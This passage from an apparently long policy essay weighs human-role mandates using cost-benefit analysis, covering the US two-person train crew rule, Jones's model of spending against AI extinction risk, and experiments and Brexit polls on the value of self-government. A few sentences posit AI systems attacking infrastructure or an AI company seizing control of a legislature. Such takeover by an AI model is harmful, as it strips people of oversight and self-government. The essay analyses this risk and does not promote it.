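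The comparison leaves out some things that would favour permanent jobs. Reassigned dispatchers might leave the company, which would make even the first row worth nothing, or they might be hours away when the software failed. Drills can become predictable, which may be why practice with puzzling instrument readings did not help the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study. If the company trains nobody new, it will eventually have no one left to drill.

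The company could address most of these weaknesses without keeping the whole crew at work. It could keep a small team on call and run unannounced drills on unfamiliar faults. Several grid companies could share the team, as long as no single event would make them all need it at once. The cheapest protection against the slower kind of loss, in which people never learn the work, may be to keep teachers and a steady number of beginners.

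Some legal compulsion would probably still be needed, because a company with reason to dismiss its dispatchers would also have reason to skip the drills. A law requiring people to make a fifth of the decisions is still a human-role mandate, though a much smaller one. Legislators could instead require the protection itself, by making the company prove in an unannounced test that its people can restore power within a set time and letting it choose how to prepare them.

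## The two-person train crew rule: a required human role whose benefit was not priced

Since June 2024, a federal rule has required most trains in the United States to carry at least two crew members, unless an exception applies or the railroad shows that a one-person crew would be at least as safe. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, estimated the rule's cost in dollars but described its benefits only in words.

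The two people are usually a locomotive engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who is in charge of it, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Technology had already allowed railroads to cut the average crew from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court decision that upheld the rule.

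### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2026 ruling

In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. Before the committee finished, another oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members helped contain the fire. The committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation.

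The agency proposed a two-person minimum in March 2016, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied instead on the two accidents and on six research reports on topics such as fatigue and teamwork.

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration withdrew its proposed two-person crew rule and drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It now said that the Quebec accident happened because the crew member broke the rules, and that one person with a good plan could have managed the response to the North Dakota accident. It knew of no accident on a one-person train that a second crew member would have prevented. It also thought a two-person rule would hold back automation, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes.

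The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The judges thought the agency had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without proper notice and without answering the safety concerns people had raised.

The FRA tried again in 2022 and issued the final rule in April 2024. It had little new evidence about crew size itself. It said it had given the research too little weight in 2019, and it cited longer trains, more accidents caused by human error, and uncertainty about new control technology.

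Under the final rule, the largest railroads need the agency's approval to run a train with one person. They have to submit a risk assessment, wait for public comment, and then report on safety every year. Smaller railroads that notify the agency and take certain precautions can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, or start new ones that don't carry the most dangerous cargoes.

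Six railroads and two trade associations sued. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, which left the rule in force. The Trump administration had defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, gave the administration "full credit" for doing so.

### The case for a second person

Without good statistics, the two sides argued about what conductors do. The Federal Railroad Administration's published rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), records testimony from the president of SMART-TD, a rail union, about driving a coal train with a small child on the track ahead. The child ignored the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved until the child moved.

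Other supporters described less dramatic emergencies. An engineer working alone has to secure the train before leaving the cab to look at a fault, and the stopped train may block a road that an ambulance needs. Firefighters wanted someone on the scene who could tell them what the train was carrying. The unions also argued that new technology had made a second person more useful, because engineers now have to watch several screens as well as the track.

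The railroads thought machines had taken over most of the conductor's work. Norfolk Southern cited positive train control, a system that can stop a train automatically to prevent some collisions and derailments. Union Pacific planned to test having conductors work from trucks, each serving several trains and going home after a regular shift. The Madison Railroad in Indiana said it had used one-person crews since 1978, at no more than 10 miles an hour, and that hiring two more people would take money from track and equipment.

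Opponents of the rule also pointed to one-person trains abroad. European freight trains commonly have only a driver, but they are far shorter than the longest American trains, which are nearly three miles long. The train that derailed at Lac-Mégantic, in Canada, also had a one-person crew.

The agency answered the automation argument well, listing eight of the conductor's safety tasks that positive train control does not perform and noting that the system still has outages. Its accident statistics were less convincing. Accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022, but Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented from the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, objected that the agency had not connected the increase to crew size. She seems to be right. The largest railroads already had at least two people on their main-line trains, so the increase can't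 show that one-person crews are more dangerous, though it may show that running a train has become harder.

The remaining evidence is a plausible mechanism and many stories. The stories make it likely that conductors sometimes save lives, but they don't show how often this happens or how often a conductor in a truck would have done as well.

With so little data, the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. In 2019 the agency declined to require a second person because nobody had shown that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it required railroads to show that one-person crews were as safe as two-person crews. The court accepted this as a precaution, quoting an earlier decision that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee".

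The rule does at least let the agency learn, which the option argument depends on. Small railroads can keep using one-person crews, and any railroad that gets special approval has to report the results. But if the agency approves very few applications from large railroads, it will learn little about whether their trains could run safely with one person.

### The $6.6 million estimate

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate, or about $945,000 a year. Two-thirds of the cost would pay for alerters, devices that sound an alarm and then brake the train if the engineer stops responding. Most of the rest would go to paperwork, risk assessments and government administration.

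None of the estimated cost was for conductors' wages. The agency reasoned that railroads already using two-person crews would have no new costs, because the rule would not change how they ran their trains.

The agency said it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars. The most specific benefit was preventing an accident in which a lone engineer collapses and nobody stops the train, which the agency thought worth preventing even if it had not happened yet. But an alerter, a machine that does part of the second person's job, can stop that train without a conductor. Alerters accounted for both this benefit and the largest cost in the estimate.

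The railroads said the estimate left out the largest cost, the wages they could have saved by moving to one-person crews. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reported that they warned labour costs would surge.

The Eleventh Circuit majority called the lost savings speculative because a railroad might get approval and keep them. It also noted that the agency's 2016 estimate did count second crew members, and put their cost at only $2 million over ten years after allowing for exceptions. Branch thought an analysis that left out labour was arbitrary. She pointed out that the 2016 estimate had included the cost of delaying or preventing new one-person operations.

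If a conductor costs $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, that $2 million over ten years, discounted in the same way, would pay for just two or three conductors. The figure makes sense only if railroads would have cut hardly any crews without the rule.

There was some reason to expect that, at least for a while. Vantuono noted in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that labour agreements already kept one-person crews off all the largest railroads. But such agreements can change, and BNSF, one of those railroads, told the agency that the rule would impede its efforts to negotiate for one-person crews, with conductors working from the ground.

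Leaving out labour costs can also affect how closely officials examine a rule. *Federal Rules*, a database kept by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the crew rule as significant but "non-major". A rule generally counts as major if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. At $120,000 a year each, about 830 conductors would cost that much.

### How many deaths would the rule have to prevent?

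US regulatory guidance does not require agencies to price every benefit. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, directs them to consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify, and to adopt a rule only if they can reasonably conclude that its benefits justify its costs. Under the 2003 version of the White House budget office's Circular A-4, which applied to the crew rule, an agency that cannot quantify an important benefit should describe it and explain why it cannot be quantified. The circular also recommends break-even analysis, the method economists had used for Hells Canyon.

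This approach treats a benefit as hard to measure, not as impossible to price in principle. It also leaves much to officials' judgement. The order gives nobody a right to sue an agency that ignores it, and the Eleventh Circuit asked only whether the FRA had acted reasonably under the railroad safety law.

The agency's published summary of costs and benefits gives no break-even figure, but the calculation is short. With the value of a statistical life at $10 million, the rule would have to prevent

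$944,942 ÷ $10,000,000 ≈ 0.094 deaths a year

or about one death every eleven years.

Preventing an accident like Lac-Mégantic would be worth much more. Forty-seven deaths at $10 million each come to $470 million, before counting injuries or the damage to the town. Preventing one such accident every 500 years would cover the official cost. If a second person had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, the rule would still cover its cost as long as accidents on that scale would otherwise happen every 50 years.

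Most of the official cost of $945,000 is for alerters, which would not have helped at Lac-Mégantic, where the train rolled away with nobody aboard. The cost is better compared with the accidents that alerters and safer procedures might prevent on small railroads, some of which run at 10 miles an hour. Those measures may not prevent even one death every eleven years.

The second person's wages change the calculation far more. The table adds the cost of conductors whom railroads would have removed without the rule, again at an assumed $120,000 each:

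| Conductors kept on by the rule | Total cost, $ million a year | Deaths it must prevent each year | Or one Lac-Mégantic every |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (official estimate) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 497 years |
| 100 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 36 years |
| 1,000 | 120.9 | 12.1 | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 600.9 | 60.1 | 9 months |

The official cost would double if the rule stopped railroads from dismissing eight conductors. The true cost would be lower if, without the rule, railroads would move some conductors into trucks instead of dismissing them, and higher if the rule also blocked cheaper ways of running trains.

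A higher cost would not by itself show that the rule is bad, because the cost and the benefit both depend on how many conductors railroads would otherwise have removed. If they would have removed 1,000, the rule keeps 1,000 more people on trains, where they might prevent accidents. If they would have removed none, the rule costs almost nothing in wages, but it also keeps no one on a train who would not have been there anyway. A defender who weighs the official $945,000 cost against another Lac-Mégantic is counting the benefit of keeping many conductors on trains but the cost of keeping very few.

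Higher costs could also cause deaths on the roads. Transtar, which owns several small railroads, warned the agency that customers might switch to trucks, which it called considerably less safe. Any extra road deaths would have to be subtracted from the deaths prevented on the railroads.

The rule therefore partly answers the critics' charge that the case for keeping people in control would justify any price. The Federal Railroad Administration imposed a requirement whose benefit it could not price, without claiming that safety was worth an unlimited sum. But it never said what cost would have been too high. An association of small railroads had estimated that many more of its members used one-person crews than the agency believed, which would have raised the rule's cost. The agency replied that it would have issued the rule even if the association's numbers were right.

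Break-even analysis could have supplied a limit, but only if officials had included the lost savings and then asked whether the rule could plausibly prevent enough accidents to justify them. If railroads would otherwise remove 5,000 conductors, the rule would have to prevent an accident like Lac-Mégantic more than once a year, which would make it very hard to defend on safety grounds. If they would remove 100, reasonable people could disagree about the rule. The agency would have needed to estimate that number, which is uncertain but no harder to forecast than many others that regulators estimate.

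### Safety, jobs and control over AI

The railroads suspected that the real purpose was to protect jobs. They told the court that the agency could always find some reason to reject an application, and that the "as safe or safer" standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The majority found no evidence for this. The unions had an interest in the jobs and the railroads had an interest in lower wages, but neither interest makes that side's claims about safety false.

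A dismissed conductor's lost income could count as a harm the rule prevents if the purpose is to protect jobs, but not if the purpose is safety. Anyone who defends the rule on safety grounds should want the second person removed once a railroad has shown that the train is as safe without them. On paper, the special approval process follows the safety rationale. But if the agency rejected well-supported applications year after year, the rule would work as job protection, whatever its intent. The agency's record of approvals will therefore be better evidence than what either side says about motives.

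The FRA argued for requiring a conductor because a second person can notice a mistake, set a hand brake or help in an emergency. Once a machine could do all of this as safely, that argument would no longer justify requiring a conductor, even if removing conductors left people with less control over the railways. The FRA did not defend the rule as a way to preserve human control over AI. Its 2022 proposal would have made railroads seek special approval for automated operations, but it dropped the approval requirement from the final rule because its other safety regulations already covered technology that did not comply with them.

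## Jones's calculation of what to pay against a catastrophe

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) used the value of a statistical life to work out what Americans should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

The simple version takes one line. At the usual $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

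to each person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the country's yearly output), which is about $85,000 a person. But it is a single payment to protect all the years a person has left, and people could pay it in instalments. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at roughly 5 per cent of GDP.

The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk. If a policy removed a tenth of it, people should pay at most a tenth as much.

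Economists also derive the $10 million from small risks, such as those workers accept in return for higher pay. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because few people could spare that much. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further dollar harder to give up.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. He treats that loss as, in effect, spending on protection. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile.

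The comparison shows that a rich country will give up a lot of output when it faces a danger on this scale, but not that it was right to do so. Jones says there is little sense that 4 per cent was the best amount. The pandemic was also short, while he is considering a decade or more of spending against a danger that people can't yet see. In earlier work, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that avoiding a pandemic with a 0.44 per cent death rate would be worth 28 per cent of GDP.

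### The full model

In the full model, AI arrives whatever anyone does, and the only choice is how much to spend on making it safer. A typical person divides an income between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is well-being during the period, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction when *x* is spent on safety, *V* is the value of life afterwards, and *β* discounts *V* because it comes later. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would through consumption.

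How much safety a dollar buys depends on three numbers. If *n* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

*δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)ⁿ]

Jones's baseline sets the risk without any spending, *δ*₀, at 1 per cent. It assumes that money could remove at most half of that risk (*φ* = 0.5) and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part (*ξ* = 0.5). Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and no amount of money could get it below 0.5 per cent.

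With these values, Jones's January 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs.

In another 33.1 per cent of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The draft's recommended spending also falls from its baseline to zero if the removable share of the risk is five times smaller, if spending is five times less effective, or if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Jones therefore does not claim that a large enough disaster justifies spending on anything that might help. In the published chapter, he concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year "can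 be justified" in most of the scenarios he considers.

### A mismatch of units in the draft

The draft's percentages look much too high on its own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 a person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, each buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so on these numbers the best amount to spend is nothing.

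The cause seems to be the length of the period. Jones values a remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption, but the model weighs it against ten years' consumption as if that were one year's. This makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. The last column of the table puts both on the same footing and leaves his other assumptions alone:

| Case | Draft's recommendation, % of GDP a year | With matching units, % of GDP a year |
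|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8 | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0 |
| Baseline, plus one future population as large as today's | 29.5 | 4.9 |
| Risk of 5% | not given | 8.3 |
| Risk of 10% | not given | 15.8 |

The simple calculation of $100,000 a person is unaffected, since it does not depend on how well spending works. The case for spending a large share of GDP also holds for anyone who thinks the risk is around 5 or 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

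Spending could also be more effective than Jones assumes. At a 1 per cent risk, spending becomes worthwhile if a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80 per cent of the removable risk. That condition may not be demanding, because a year of American GDP is about $29 trillion and the cheapest precautions probably achieve far more per dollar than the average one. But nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and the recommendation depends heavily on it.

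### Why the answer is finite

In Jones's model, even the risk of extinction does not justify unlimited spending. A person who dies loses the value of the life ahead, which is large but finite, and spending can at most remove the risk. Each extra dollar spent also hurts more than the last, because the person has less left to live on.

The economist Martin Weitzman obtained a very different result for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", there is no upper limit to what people should give up now to have a little more to consume in the future.

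The theorem requires extreme outcomes to be fairly likely and the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as people approach having nothing. Suppose each successively worse outcome leaves people with half as much to consume and is half as likely. Under a common formula for well-being, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. At half the probability, each outcome then adds twice as much to the average value of an extra dollar as the one before, so the average has no limit. If each outcome were only a tenth as likely as the one before, it would add 60 per cent less than the one before, and the average would be finite.

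Jones uses the same formula for well-being. His answer stays finite because the disaster in his model is death, which ends a person's well-being. In Weitzman's model, people survive with almost nothing and their well-being falls without limit. Weitzman recognised that capping how bad the worst case can be makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the cap.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. He found it implausible that people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, because they don't do so for other remote dangers.

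The objection that the case for human control would justify any price therefore applies to defenders who rely on the dismal theorem, but not to those who use Jones's method. That method limits how much is worth paying, and the right amount may be zero.

### Counting future generations

Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. He also tries adding one future population as large as today's, valuing each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American because it is a whole life. With matching units, this addition alone raises the recommended spending from zero to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Adding a thousand such populations would raise it to more than two-thirds of GDP.

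In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on this kind of reasoning. They are discussing an argument made by longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Its premise, which many people reject, is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument "overshoots", because governments that followed it would impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept this.

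They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do, even if future generations count for nothing. Their estimate of the danger starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion of up to 9 billion people, so an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about

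5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%

which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little under 0.6 percentage points of this. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, but argue that their conclusion often requires only that the risks exceed some low value.

The spending Shulman and Thornley support is limited because it depends on what living people would pay for their own safety. The money would go to specific precautions, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, which a government can cost and compare. Some people would also pay to protect future generations, for instance by building refuges from which civilisation could recover. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund those to the extent that people today are willing to pay for them. They expect this approach to reduce extinction risk by almost as much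 as a strong longtermist policy would.

### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

Break-even analysis can test a particular programme without a forecast of how well it will work. In March 2026 RAND, a policy research institute, published a break-even study of a $10 billion programme of AI safety research. A rough version of the calculation needs only Jones's value of life. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, so the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by

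$10 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.000003

or three in a million. Jones's baseline implies that the first $10 billion would lower it by about 1.2 in a million, so the programme would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes.

No test could distinguish a programme that achieved a reduction of three in a million from one that achieved nothing, even though such a small reduction sounds easy. The low threshold is a good reason to fund safety research only if that research has a credible way of making AI safer.

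Better estimates of the danger would help. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government should have the most severe AI risks priced, as it has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Someone would still have to judge how much a given policy reduced those risks.

### What a human-role mandate would buy

Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). He was not writing about requirements to keep people in particular jobs. His figures put a monetary value on preventing deaths through safety spending, but nobody knows how much keeping humans in control through a mandate would affect the chance of a deadly catastrophe.

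A mandate to keep humans in control might lower the chance of a catastrophe. People who still ran power grids, ports and hospitals could keep them going during an attack by AI systems, or refuse to carry out a harmful instruction. But if the catastrophe were an engineered pathogen, keeping dispatchers in a control room might make no difference. The mandate could even increase the danger if it shifted AI development to a country that took less care, and any deaths from slower medical progress would also count against it.

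The justified payment shrinks in proportion to the share of the risk that mandates remove. The table assumes a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying at some point in the next twenty years, and ignores discounting:

| Share of the risk removed | Most worth paying per person, $ a year | Total for the United States, $ a year | Share of GDP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 5,000 | 1.7 trillion | 5.9% |
| 10% | 500 | 170 billion | 0.6% |
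| 1% | 50 | 17 billion | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1.7 billion | 0.006% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mandates that cost 1 per cent of GDP would have to remove about 17 per cent of the risk. That is demanding, and anyone defending the mandates would need to explain which catastrophes the people in those jobs could prevent and how.

To justify its cost of $10 million a year, the invented control room would have to remove only one part in 170,000 of the risk. A defender could assert this about almost any job, and a critic could not disprove it. Judging many mandates together is more informative. If 17,000 workplaces each had a rule that cost $10 million a year, the rules would cost $170 billion a year in total and would have to remove a tenth of the risk. They might remove none of it if the people in those jobs approved whatever the software proposed. Insurance against blackouts is a separate benefit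 of keeping the dispatchers, and it is much easier to estimate.

Another shortcoming of Jones's method is that it doesn't measure the harm to people who lose their influence but go on living, as they might in the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The value of a statistical life covers only the risk of death. Estimates of the risk from AI often combine extinction with loss of influence. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". Multiplying that 5 per cent by $10 million would count everyone who lost their influence as dead.

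If half of the 5 per cent risk were disempowerment without mass death, the case for spending to save lives would rest on a risk of 2.5 per cent. Mandates might do more to reduce the other half, but valuing that reduction would require an estimate of what people would pay to keep a say in how their society is run, separate from what they would pay to stay alive. Jones does not provide that estimate.

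## Self-government and the limits of cost-benefit analysis

Economists have measured what people will pay to make their own decisions, but only in laboratories and for small sums. People usually have a practical reason for wanting to decide, since they expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would. To measure what deciding is worth for its own sake, an experimenter therefore has to separate that value from the value of the results people expect.

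In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired each "principal" with an "agent". The principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to the agent. Principals stated the least effort from the agent that would make them willing to delegate. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive to them. Each option amounted to a gamble for known sums of money, and the principals later put a cash value on the two gambles with no decision attached. If they had cared only about money, the two values would have matched. On average they valued the gamble from delegating about 17 per cent more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to keep the decision.

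*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants estimated their own chance of answering a quiz question correctly and a partner's chance of answering a different one. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they were right and one that paid $20 if their partner was. Suppose a participant gives herself a 45 per cent chance and her partner 50 per cent. Betting on herself is worth $9 on average and betting on him $10, so if she bets on herself she pays $1 for control. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices if they had wanted only money. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

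Overconfidence cannot explain that gap, because the estimates came first. An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), reports that giving people more information about their partners did little to reduce the premium, so unease about a stranger's ability probably does not explain the gap either. The most common premium was zero, but over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid control.

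Neither experiment supports applying 8 to 15 per cent to American output, which would give $2.3 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Participants controlled a whole decision about their own money, whereas a voter has one vote among millions. Groups may also value control differently. In a later experiment, teams that agreed easily valued keeping a decision much less than individuals did, while teams that argued valued it very highly. None of the participants in these experiments risked losing control over the rest of their lives.

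### British polling on self-government and its price

British polls around the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union come closer to a collective decision. Pollsters asked people both how much self-government mattered to them and what economic loss they would accept. The answers do not show whether leaving was right.

For *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*, Ashcroft (2016) surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted. Among Leave voters, 49 per cent gave as their main reason "the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK". Another 33 per cent chose control over immigration and borders, 13 per cent chose the lack of a say over the EU's future growth or powers, and 6 per cent chose trade and the economy. According to What UK Thinks' *What was the most important reason for you voting to leave*, the question asked people to rank the listed reasons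 even if other reasons had mattered to them. The results therefore show which listed reason people put first, but not how much they would give up for it.

Many Leave voters did not expect to give up much. In Ashcroft's poll, 69 per cent of them thought the decision might make the country a bit better or worse off, but probably wouldn't make much difference.

A year later the polling company YouGov asked about cost directly. It surveyed more than 4,900 people between 12 and 19 July 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *Old Leave voters think Brexit is worth it even if their kids*. Leave voters said whether "significant damage to the British economy" would be a price worth paying for bringing Britain out of the EU, and Remain voters whether it would be worth paying to stay in. A second question replaced the damage with the loss of their own job or a relative's. Smith (2017), in *The 'extremists'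 on both sides of the Brexit debate*, reports the answers:

| Price | Leave voters: worth it | Leave voters: not worth it | Remain voters: worth it | Remain voters: not worth it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Significant damage to the economy | 61% | 20% | 34% | 38% |
| A job in the family | 39% | 38% | 18% | 61% |

Support fell on both sides when the harm was personal, and fell further when YouGov named sums of money in a poll for Open Britain, the successor to the main Remain campaign group. Only one in ten Leave voters would accept losing more than £100 a month, according to City A.M.'s *Four charts showing who is and isn't prepared to be financially worse*, and most people of all views would accept no loss at all. "Significant damage" can mean a loss that falls on someone else, so the 61 per cent is poor evidence of what people would pay themselves.

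People's answers also changed when the sum stayed the same. In spring 2016 YouGov asked people how they would vote if leaving made them £100 a year worse off on average. What UK Thinks' *How would you vote in the referendum if people would on average* shows Remain leading by 56 per cent to 44 in mid-April and trailing by 49 to 51 in early June. Something other than the sum had changed people's answers, perhaps the campaign.

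Rohr, Pollitt and colleagues (2017), in *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?*, tried to isolate the power to make laws, which none of these questions does. In February 2017, they had 917 people choose between packages that varied seven features of Britain's future relationship with the EU, including trade, travel, who made which laws, and how much Britain paid into the EU budget. Because the payment also varied, the researchers could work out how much people would pay for each of the other features. Avoiding high extra costs on trade in goods was worth about £17 a week per household, and the power to make trade deals independently was worth about £12. On average, people also wanted Britain to make all its own laws, but they valued that less than either.

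That average combines opposite views. People without degrees wanted Britain to make all its own laws, while people with degrees preferred to remain subject to some EU law. Rohr and colleagues treat the sums as rough orders of magnitude, partly because some people may have liked paying into the budget as a sign of a continuing relationship. Still, the study shows that researchers can get usable answers by asking people to weigh law-making against trade.

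### What willingness to pay can miss

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have several reasons to think that such figures miss something about collective agency. Some are reasons to measure better, while others would apply even to a perfect survey.

Willingness to pay depends on income, and losing self-government could change people's incomes. Suppose a woman earning $50,000 would pay 4 per cent of it, or $2,000 a year, to keep a say in how her country is run. If people like her lost their influence and her income fell to $10,000 as a result, the same 4 per cent would be $400. An economist would then value her say at a fifth of the earlier amount, although she might need it more. If AI instead made her richer, the figure would go up.

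Elizabeth Anderson makes a related point about the value of a statistical life in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Many workers take dangerous jobs because they have families to support and few alternatives, so the extra pay they accept reflects their circumstances as well as their values. People who are short of money might sell their political influence cheaply for the same reason.

Economists can respond by asking people before the loss, giving more weight to the answers of the poor, or asking how much compensation people would demand instead of how much they would pay. These are improvements, but the analyst still has to choose whose starting income counts. That choice assumes an answer to how income should be distributed, which is a question for a self-governing people to decide.

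A second argument is that adding up private valuations is different from deciding together. Suppose two people would each pay £10 for their country to make a certain law itself, and a third would pay £50 for it not to. The third person wins by £30 if their valuations are added up, but loses two to one if they vote.

In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Amartya Sen notes that what one person would pay for toothpaste doesn't normally depend on what anyone else would pay. A contribution to protecting the environment is different, because it may be pointless unless others contribute too. Similarly, someone might give $100 a year to keep human officials in charge if everyone else did, but nothing if she were the only one. If a survey asks how much she would pay without specifying what others will do, she has to guess.

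Mark Sagoff goes further in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), arguing that people act as consumers when they choose a holiday and as citizens when they judge what their society should do. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more of them would have visited the resort than the wilderness, yet nearly all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff thinks it is a category mistake to treat a citizen's judgement as one more thing that person would pay for. He points out that economists defend their own policy views with arguments and would not settle them by finding out who would pay most.

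The Leave voters who cited a principle about where decisions should be made were giving the kind of judgement Sagoff has in mind, and so were the people who thought it right to pool some decisions with other countries. Averaging the two judgements in pounds per week would not show Parliament which side had the better case, though Parliament might still want to know the average before it voted. Sen's difficulty also has a practical remedy, since a survey can specify that everyone will pay. The argument therefore seems to be a much stronger objection to deciding by the sum alone than to calculating it.

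People's preferences may also adapt after a loss. Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that people who live with lasting deprivation often get by through adjusting their desires to what seems possible, so a survey may find them fairly content. If a society handed most public decisions to AI, people who grew up afterwards might say they would pay nothing to take part in those decisions, and an analyst could conclude that nothing of value had been lost.

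This is a good reason to ask people before an irreversible change, but their answers can change too. RAND's *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?* reports that the same people rejected leaving without a deal more firmly when researchers asked them again a year later. They may have adapted, learned something new or been influenced by a year of debate.

The argument also needs a limit, because people sometimes stop wanting something and lose nothing by it. Few ship passengers miss the days when crews navigated by sextant. Someone who dismissed every report of contentment as adaptation could never discover that a change had been harmless. A fairer test would be to ask people who have lived under both arrangements and can still choose either. This test is unavailable after a permanent loss, when defenders of human control would most want it, because people can no longer choose the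 old arrangement.

The last argument is that self-government is the standing to trade one good for another, so it is a mistake to list it among those goods. A self-governing country can, for example, spend less on its electricity grid and more on its hospitals, see how that goes and reverse the decision. Anderson similarly holds that democratic freedom works through voice, with citizens giving each other reasons and answering them, whereas a buyer in a market needs only to pay or walk away. Sen adds in *Development as Freedom* that public discussion helps people work out what they value. If so, people who gave up that discussion would lose part of the process that forms the preferences economists want to measure.

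Suppose an AI company promises every citizen $20,000 a year, forever, in return for control of the legislature. The money might be worth more to many people than their vote. But the citizens could no longer enforce the promise, because the company would write the laws on contracts, prices, and what counts as $20,000. Part of the argument against selling self-government is therefore practical.

But delegation usually gives up much less than this. When a legislature lets software balance the grid, it uses its authority to decide, just as it does when it gives a central bank control of interest rates. If it can take that control back, the people have given up some control over electricity but kept the authority to make such decisions. The argument applies to a permanent transfer, or to so many small transfers that the legislature can no longer reverse them. It gives no reason to exempt the loss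 of any single task from cost-benefit analysis.

### What follows from having no common scale

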